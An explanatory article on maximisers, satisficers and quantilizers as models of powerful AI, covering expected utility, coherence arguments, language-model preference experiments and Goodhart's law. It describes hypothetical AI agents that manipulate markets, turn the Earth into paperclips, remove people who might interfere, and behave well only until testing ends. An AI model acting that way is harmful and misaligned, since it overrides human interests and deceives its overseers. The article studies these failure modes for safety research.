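# Utility maximisers, quantilizers and bounded optimisation as models of powerful agents

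## What are a maximiser, a satisficer and a quantilizer?

A utility maximiser, a satisficer and a quantilizer are simplified models of an agent, each with a different rule for choosing among actions that have been scored. A maximiser takes the action with the highest score, a satisficer takes one that scores high enough, and a quantilizer picks at random from the top slice of the actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might take. The first two models come from the study of human choice. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers adopted them, and added the quantilizer, to reason about a machine that is very good at achieving whatever it is instructed to achieve. Because instructions usually leave something out, researchers use these models to ask what each kind of agent would do with a slightly wrong goal, and whether it would help to keep the agent from simply taking the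 highest-scoring action.

### Expected utility

The score is an expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. With the umbrella, the walker ends up dry but encumbered, whatever the weather. Without it, the walker ends up wet if it rains, and dry and unencumbered if it does not. A utility function gives each of these outcomes a number, higher for outcomes the walker prefers: say 0 for wet, 5 for dry but encumbered, 10 for dry and free. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely it is if the agent does A:

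EU(A) = Σ Pr(o, if A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

If the chance of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The sizes of the gaps between these numbers matter as well as their order. If the numbers were 2, 4 and 8, the order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. A utility function can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong act because the gaps are the wrong size. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which act is best. Utility doesn't have to stand for money or pleasure. Most decision theorists now treat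 it as a measure of preference, and an agent can prefer anything, selfish or not.

### Proxy and true value

Anyone who gives an agent a goal has to choose something the agent can measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists familiar examples: people care about education but measure test scores, care about health but count steps, and care about welfare but track GDP. The measure the agent pursues is called the proxy, U, and what its designers care about is called the true value, V.

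A proxy can differ from true value in several ways. It may respond to only some of the features that matter. It may respond to all of them but weigh them wrongly, for example by using a plain sum instead of a weighted one. Or it may track something the designers don't care about, in the hope that it correlates with what they do care about. As Neth points out, using a proxy can still be reasonable, because true value is often too complicated to measure or even write down, and a decision has to be based on something.

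The hidden cost, c, is the amount by which the proxy U overstates the true value V, so V = U − c. The essay *When to use quantilization* makes the same split with the sign reversed, treating true value as an explicit reward plus an implicit one that the explicit reward leaves out. In the basic setting for quantilizers, the implicit reward is never positive, so c is never negative. Assuming that the proxy can overstate an action's value but never understate it is substantive, because real measures can err in both directions.

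### The three agents

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Mathematicians write this as arg max, the input at which a function reaches its highest value. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat arg max as the simplest model of optimisation, at least for an agent that stands outside the world it acts on, and regard most other optimisation as a variant of it. The choice depends only on the score, so a maximiser picks an action that scores 100.1 over one that scores 100, however strange the means. If the score is a proxy for V, then V itself has no effect on the choice.

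A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. In the first version of the umbrella case, a satisficer with a threshold of 4 would accept either act, and one with a threshold of 5 would accept only taking the umbrella. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 doubted that people facing choices of any complexity carry out the computations that maximising requires. In *Satisficing*, a survey of later research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) find two elements in Simon's proposal. One is a search in which the agent looks at options in turn and stops at an acceptable one. The other is the threshold, which Simon called an aspiration level. It can change during the search, and a house-hunter may have separate thresholds for price, floor size and location.

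Theorists tend to drop that second element when they apply the word to powerful machines. Simon's satisficer accepts a good enough option because finding the best one is too hard, whereas in the AI literature the threshold restrains an agent that may well be able to find the best. Without a search order, the definition also does not specify which of the acceptable actions the agent will take.

A quantilizer draws an action at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution, P, gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. Suppose P describes a human trader and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then acts as if it had collected a very large number of plans the trader might produce, ranked them by expected utility, kept the best hundredth and picked one of those at random. With q = 1, it keeps every plan and so imitates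 the trader. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximiser restricted to actions the trader might conceivably take.

Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser, and presents the rule as a way to make satisficing precise. It also reports that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of acting on the base distribution. The quantilizer is the best-known example of bounded optimisation, meaning any rule that limits how strongly an agent favours the options its proxy ranks highest. Some authors prefer the terms "mild" or "soft" optimisation.

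### An agent told to make money

Taylor's example is a maximiser that is tasked with making money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. The table below gives illustrative numbers for a similar case. The base distribution represents a human trader, and each value of U is an average over the plan's possible outcomes.

| Plan | Base probability P | Proxy U | Hidden cost c | True value V = U − c |
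|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trade carefully | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Trade aggressively | 0.0999 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Manipulate the market and cause a crash | 0.0001 | 100 | 1000 | −900 |

An agent that simply imitates the trader gets the base distribution's averages:

- U: 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.0999 × 6 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 2.31
- c: 0.0999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1000 ≈ 0.20
- V: 2.31 − 0.20 = 2.11

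U looks like a good proxy when judged by the trader's ordinary conduct. On average it overstates true value by less than a tenth, and it correctly ranks the first three plans, which make up 99.99% of what the trader does. An auditor who checked a thousand of the trader's decisions would most likely never see the fourth plan.

The maximiser manipulates the market, because that scores 100 and nothing else scores above 6. It therefore causes the crash with certainty, for a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −900. In the base distribution, the crash accounts for about half of the average hidden cost (0.1 of the 0.20), but the trader's average can absorb it because the crash has only a one in ten thousand chance of happening.

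The disaster requires both maximising and the error in U. An agent that maximised V would trade aggressively and earn 5, the best result in the table. The trader averages 2.11 even with the error in U.

### How far an agent departs from its base distribution

The trader and the maximiser differ in how they spread probability over the same four plans, and much of the theory needs a number for the size of such a difference. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution p and a reference distribution r, it is

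KL(p‖r) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / r(x) ), summed over all options x.

The formula averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each option has become, weighting each option by its new probability. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

When there are only two options, the sum has two terms. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives this case as p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), where p and r are now the two probabilities of the first option. Take a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. A mouse that moves at random goes towards the cheese with probability 0.5. Another mouse does so with probability 0.8. The divergence of the second mouse from the first is

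0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese departs further, by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains such a number in terms of likelihood. As we watch the 0.8 mouse make more moves, a random mouse becomes less likely to produce the same tally. In the long run, each further move multiplies that likelihood by about e^(−0.19), or 0.82. The larger the divergence, the faster it becomes implausible that the moves came from the reference distribution.

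KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match exactly, and it is never negative. It is infinite if the new distribution gives some probability to an option that has zero probability under the reference. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the direction of comparison, so swapping the two mice changes the answer to 0.22 nats.

In the trading example, the maximiser puts all its probability on a plan that the trader chooses with probability 0.0001, so its divergence from the trader is ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats. This divergence is one way to measure optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly choice is concentrated on actions that score high on the proxy. The measure is imperfect because it captures only how far the probabilities move, not whether they move towards high-scoring actions. An agent that always held the index fund, the lowest-scoring plan in the table, would also diverge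 from the trader, by 0.69 nats.

### What such a model is for

None of this requires a real agent to have a utility function or a table of plans in its head. Economists have long defended the maximiser on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the defence to Milton Friedman's "as if" method of 1953, which claims only that people behave as if they maximised utility and concedes that they do not literally do so. Friedman wanted to judge a model by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, but Simon disagreed and wanted models of how people actually reach decisions. Philosophers are still divided on the issue. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a reading on which utilities are psychologically real with one on which they merely represent an agent's preferences.

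The weaker reading is enough to predict much about powerful agents. Under the model, if something pursues U strongly enough, it will end up with the plan that U ranks highest, whatever that plan is. A trading program that discovered market manipulation through trial and error would cause the same crash as one that had calculated expected utilities, because both would have chosen the same plan.

Whether a given system strongly pursues some U then depends on how well the model fits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures this, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps to predict what it does. The procedure compares the system's behaviour with that of imaginary agents that pursue U at every level of competence, finds the agent that predicts the behaviour best, and records how much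 better it predicts than random choice would. In the paper's mouse example, the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the one that always reaches it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. In this simple case, the scores equal the KL divergences from random movement.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that any score reflects only the fit between a formal model and the system it describes. This does not seem to undermine the conditional prediction. It is a larger problem for anyone who wants to infer, from a system looking like a maximiser in tests, what it would do in very different conditions. Neth notes that it is controversial whether utility maximisation is a good model of AI systems at all, and the reasons for using it need to be argued for separately.

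The maximiser is an idealisation that no machine fully matches. Even in chess, nobody can find the best move by checking every possible game, because there are roughly 10^120 of them, as Artinger and colleagues note. Demski and Garrabrant add that arg max treats the agent like a video game player, who acts on the game from outside and can hold all of it in mind. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to change, and is smaller than that world.

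The quantilizer differs in that Taylor proposed it as a design for AI systems as well as an object of theory. It therefore has to behave acceptably if someone builds it, even if it describes no existing agent. Whether it does depends heavily on where its base distribution comes from.

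## Why are powerful agents modelled as utility maximisers?

The main argument for modelling a powerful agent as a utility maximiser is that any other agent would, in some situations, give up things it wants and get nothing in return, which a sufficiently capable agent presumably wouldn't do. The argument combines a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s with claims about losses and about advanced AI. Nobody disputes the theorem, but critics have challenged all of the added claims.

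### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. It involves four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
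3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between A and C.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. This holds whatever C is.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

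In the umbrella example, the walker likes being dry and unencumbered best and being wet least, so we can set the utilities of those outcomes at 10 and 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between them is exactly as good to the walker as being dry but encumbered for certain. If it is a 50:50 gamble, then being dry but encumbered has a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Independence lets us replace the middle outcome with that gamble in any larger lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the walker prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of the best one.

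### Money pumps and the coherence argument

The theorem doesn't imply that breaking an axiom harms an agent. Showing this takes a separate argument, usually a money pump. A money pump is a series of trades that the agent willingly makes, one at a time, and that leaves it worse off than when it started.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by the research group AI Impacts, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent will pay a penny for any swap to a fruit it prefers, and starts with an apple and 100 pence. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple. It now has the same apple but only 97 pence, and after 33 such rounds it has the apple and one penny. No utility function fits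 these preferences, because it would have to assign the quince a higher number than the apple, the apple a higher number than the pear, and the pear a higher number than the quince.

Theorists call this a coherence argument. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used such arguments in 2007 and 2008 to predict how advanced AI would behave, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed them further. The usual version relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse for the agent than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none. It runs as follows:

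1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will act as if they maximise expected utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) adds that the conclusion is useful only if it helps us predict what such agents will do. Bales argues that each step fails as stated, but a weaker version of each survives.

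### Does an agent have to compare everything?

The fruit trader loses money because its preferences are circular, which violates transitivity. Completeness is harder to defend. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses. The complete class theorem, which advocates also cite, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. This leaves open whether an agent with incomplete preferences must run that risk.

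*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule still has no preference when the bale gets slightly bigger, whereas a mule that was indifferent between the two would then choose the bale. Suppose the mule has a 10 kg bale, and someone offers to swap the bale for water and then the water for a 9 kg bale. The mule has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it has lost a kilogram of hay for nothing.

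But the mule's preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent never take an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the mule can still swap the 10 kg bale for the water, but then has to refuse the 9 kg bale. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the smaller bale to the water. The mule therefore avoids the loss even though no utility function represents its preferences.

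Petersen proves a more general result for agents that compare whole plans instead of single swaps. Suppose an agent discards any plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, and never switches to a plan that is strictly worse than an earlier option. If it also looks ahead in the right way, it avoids sure losses and never misses sure gains, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

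Wentworth and Lorell (2023) object in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to fill them. They model such an agent as two people, David and John, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If these are the only swaps on offer, the pair stays stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni. If each agrees to give up his veto, the pair can move from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni. David's utility then goes from 1 to 3 to 2 and John's from 2 to 1 to 3, so each ends up 1 better off. Because one swap may come up more often than the other, Wentworth and Lorell have the pair decide at random whether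 to drop each veto. They set the probabilities so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni in some of the cases where it would have had mushroom. After the draw, the pair no longer has the gap in its preferences that kept it stuck. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent benefits from completing them.

The benefit depends on how the pair trades. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, David and John ignore the future when they judge a swap but plan for it when they sign the agreement. If the pair knew they would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, Petersen's rule would already exclude keeping the mushroom pizza, because a plan that ends with pepperoni beats it. They wouldn't need to rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni. Once an agent that follows this rule settles on a plan, it may look like a maximiser,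 but Petersen argues that this doesn't show its preferences are complete, because it could equally well have settled on another plan.

So incomplete preferences seem compatible with avoiding losses, at least for an agent that can plan ahead. This matters in practice because Thornley wants to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down. But Bales, who is interested only in predicting behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness works, though he doesn't argue for this in detail.

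Continuity is a clearer gap in the argument, since Bales finds no money pump against agents that violate it. Suppose an agent refuses any gamble that carries any chance of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of that outcome, and the same to remove a 0.01% chance. This isn't a sure loss, though it may look odd, because the agent gets a reduction in risk that it cares about. An agent that assigned infinite disvalue to the outcome would behave this way. Bales suggests either keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption or using a mathematical model that does without it.

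### Would an advanced agent avoid every loss?

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, that would not show that advanced AI will avoid them all. The argument that it will is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and competition will weed out systems that waste resources. Bales accepts that these pressures would make AI less exploitable, but doubts that they would remove every exploitable preference.

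One reason for doubt is that company boards can have circular preferences like the fruit trader's. Suppose a board of three decides by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way, presumably because few people manage to exploit it or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

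A money pump also does no harm unless someone operates it, which requires knowing the agent's preferences and having the right goods to trade. Lying to the agent may well be easier, and can work even on a perfect utility maximiser. Satisfying the axioms everywhere also takes a lot of computation. Exact maximisation over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable, and the effort put into consistency could go towards something more useful, such as understanding the stock market. Bales therefore expects advanced AI to resemble a maximiser more closely than it otherwise would, mainly in situations that it often meets or in which others are likely to exploit it.

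AI Impacts reaches a similar view by considering when an agent would correct inconsistent preferences. The agent would have to notice the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to care, want to fix the problem, and be able to change its own preferences. The pressure towards consistency may therefore be real but too weak to matter in many cases.

Pressure towards coherence has not made humans consistent utility maximisers. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) mentions the Allais paradox, in which people break the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice maximises expected utility only if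 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second only if the reverse is true. Human behaviour is only weak evidence about AI systems, because they may change much faster than humans have.

### Can any behaviour count as maximising?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that even if advanced AI acts as if it maximises expected utility, this may not tell us anything, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* is the best-known statement of this objection. Grace illustrates it with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature is a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. Bales uses the same reasoning to defend an agent that pays pennies to trade fruit in a circle. If the agent values a quince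 more than an apple at noon, and an apple more than a quince an hour later, its trades are consistent and worth what it paid.

So coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour, and can't by themselves show that advanced AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone that it will be dangerous.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is logically possible for a utility maximiser, but replies that coherence still affects which behaviour is likely. On this view, coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access that used to cost $5. An observer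 could suppose that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, it has a reason to change its behaviour, and its makers have a reason to change the program.

Grace expects such changes to produce agents that pursue roughly what they pursued before, with less waste, and few that aim for an exact series of twitches. This conjecture seems plausible for systems that start out pursuing money, points or clicks. AI Impacts also adopts it, with the caveat that agents without anything like preferences may not face pressure to change in this way.

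The reply assumes much of what the argument was supposed to establish, because it starts with agents that already have ordinary preferences. Bales makes the related point that the maximiser model is informative only if we restrict which utility functions an agent might have, for example to fairly simple ones. MacDermott and colleagues do this when they measure goal-directedness by how well one particular utility function predicts behaviour. To justify such a restriction, researchers need evidence about how real systems choose.

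### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the answers. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation with variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that a model chooses x over y is

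P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, preferences formed a circle like the fruit trader's in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing by coin flip would produce a circle in 25% of triples.

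However, averaging can make a model's choices look more consistent than they are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model answered twelve sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, which matched none of that model's individual sets.

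Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, so some of the consistency they report may come from the averaging. Still, the models in the moral test were far from random. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and choosing by coin flip would produce answers that fit a single ranking of all seven about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹), compared with 60% for the models.

Wasson and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning first, which probably matters. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that those that reasoned before answering complied more often. One of them, a small version of Qwen3, switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger than the sure payment. It was less like a maximiser in other ways. It strongly preferred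 known odds to unknown ones, and it stopped gambling altogether when a prompt told it to act mildly afraid.

The results for gambles otherwise fit the maximiser model fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger a model was, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost always avoided clearly inferior ones. But the strength of their preferences shifted when an option changed position on the list, or when the researchers added a third option that was plainly worse. Such shifts alter a choice only when two options are nearly tied. That may partly explain why order had so much influence on the moral questions, where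 many preferences were weak.

A consistent ranking might still have little to do with what a model does in other settings. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

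Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because adding an instruction to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They also didn't simply ignore the prize, because when winning would fund something plainly harmful, their text beat the version with no prize only 40.5% of the time. A maximiser of the fitted utilities would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked higher, provided it believed the offer. These models may be maximising something else, such as doing what the user asks, but their choices between outcomes did not predict which ones they would work harder for.

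## How does selecting hard on an imperfect measure go wrong?

In the trading example, the proxy was fairly accurate for the trader's ordinary plans but badly wrong about the plan that scored highest. Selecting hard means picking the top-scoring options, so the harm depends more on a measure's errors among those options than on its average accuracy.

### What the objective leaves out

The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine needn't have humanlike motives, so its only goal could be to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might give it such a goal by mistake. It would then turn the Earth, and later growing parts of space, into paperclip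 factories. It would do this because its goal gives no weight to anything except paperclips, not because it is hostile to people.

Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, optimising it will often push the others to extreme values. This happens when the variables compete for resources. Suppose a system divides a factory's budget between production and chimney filters, and its objective counts only production. Every pound spent on filters reduces production, so the system does best on its objective by spending nothing on them. A less thorough optimiser might have left some filters in place because it never considered cutting them.

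*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim isn't obviously true of modest objectives. A system that has to make exactly 15 widgets may not need to change much. But suppose its utility is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. Its expected utility is then

−(E[w] − 15)² − Var(w).

Making 15 widgets on average satisfies the first term. The second term penalises variance, so it still rewards making the output ever more certain, which pushes the variance to an extreme. The system could do this by building spare capacity, taking over its supply chain or removing people who might interfere.

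### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart happens because the measure is noisy. A high score reflects partly true value and partly luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. In MIRI's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well.

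In extremal Goodhart, very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings could predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, if someone uses wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, the windmills may slow the wind. This can happen even if they understood the original relationship perfectly.

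Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may not have happened, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

The market crash in the earlier trading example is an extremal failure. We can see it emerge in best-of-n selection, which draws n plans from the trader's usual distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

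| Plans drawn (n) | Chance of picking the crash | Average proxy U | Average true value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.9 | −4.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 14.9 | −81 |

Drawing ten plans raises the trader's average result, and someone who tested the method at that level would most likely see only improvement. With a hundred plans, the average true value is already negative, although the proxy is still rising.

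Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four variants tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation pressure increases. They offer this as a rough pattern, without proof. Adversaries come last partly because they have a reason to behave well until testing is over. The system's own search may also produce some adversaries, since a large enough space of options will contain some that act strategically, and only a powerful search will find them. The ordering seems less convincing for adversaries who already exist, because a cash reward was enough for the cobra breeders. Still, the ordering implies that a method that handles noise under weak pressure may not help against the other three variants.

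### The optimiser's curse

In a simple example of the regressional case, the proxy score is U = V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). U then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest proxy score among 1,000 options averages about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Since V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score. The option with the highest score therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, with error making up the rest of its score.

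Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this disappointment arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average for the option it describes. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

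Selecting harder still helps when true value and error are both normally distributed. With a million options instead of 1,000, the winner's expected true value rises from 2.3 to 3.4. This is a reason to agree with *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which denies that the regressional case is an example of Goodhart's law.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about options of that kind before choosing. In the example with 1,000 options, this halves every score. The adjustment removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent still chooses the same option.

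Sometimes the adjustment improves the choice. Demski and Garrabrant imagine true values with a variance of 1 and a measurement that is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 10.5 almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, and a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so the second option is better despite its much lower score. However, the calculation is often intractable in realistic cases, and its accuracy depends on the probabilities that go into it.

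### Heavy-tailed error

The normal case is benign because large errors are so rare. A heavy-tailed error is one whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If V stays the same but the error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², the error is heavy-tailed but still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the overall correlation between U and V is still 0.71.

Consider two ways for an option to score 10. It could have V = 5 and X = 5, or it could have V = 0 and X = 10. When both parts are normal, their relative likelihoods are e^(−25) and e^(−50), so the even split is about 70 billion times more likely. With the heavy-tailed error, they are

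- even split: e^(−12.5) / 26² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹
- all error: 1 / 101² ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁵

and the option with no true value at all is about 18,000 times more likely. The next table gives the expected true value of an option at each score.

| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

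At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide to true value. But the best of 1,000 options on this proxy typically scores about 7, of which only 0.6 is true value. An agent that knew how the errors were distributed would pass over its top scorers and choose an option that scored around 3.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of stricter selection depends on the tails of the distributions, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If both the goal V and the error are normal, the correlation between V and the measure U among the top scorers fades to zero, but extremely slowly. If V has a ceiling and the error is exponential, the average V of the top scorers rises to a plateau. If V has a ceiling and the error follows a power law, so that its tail shrinks only as fast as some power of the error's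 size, the average V of the top scorers rises and then falls back to the average across all options. While it falls, the correlation between U and V among the top scorers is negative.

Selecting hard can still work when the error has a power-law tail, if the true value V has an even heavier tail. The top scorers are then mostly options with high true value, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls benign Goodhart.

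A high overall correlation between the proxy and the goal gives little protection. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that even with a correlation of 0.99, narrowing the choice to fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive.

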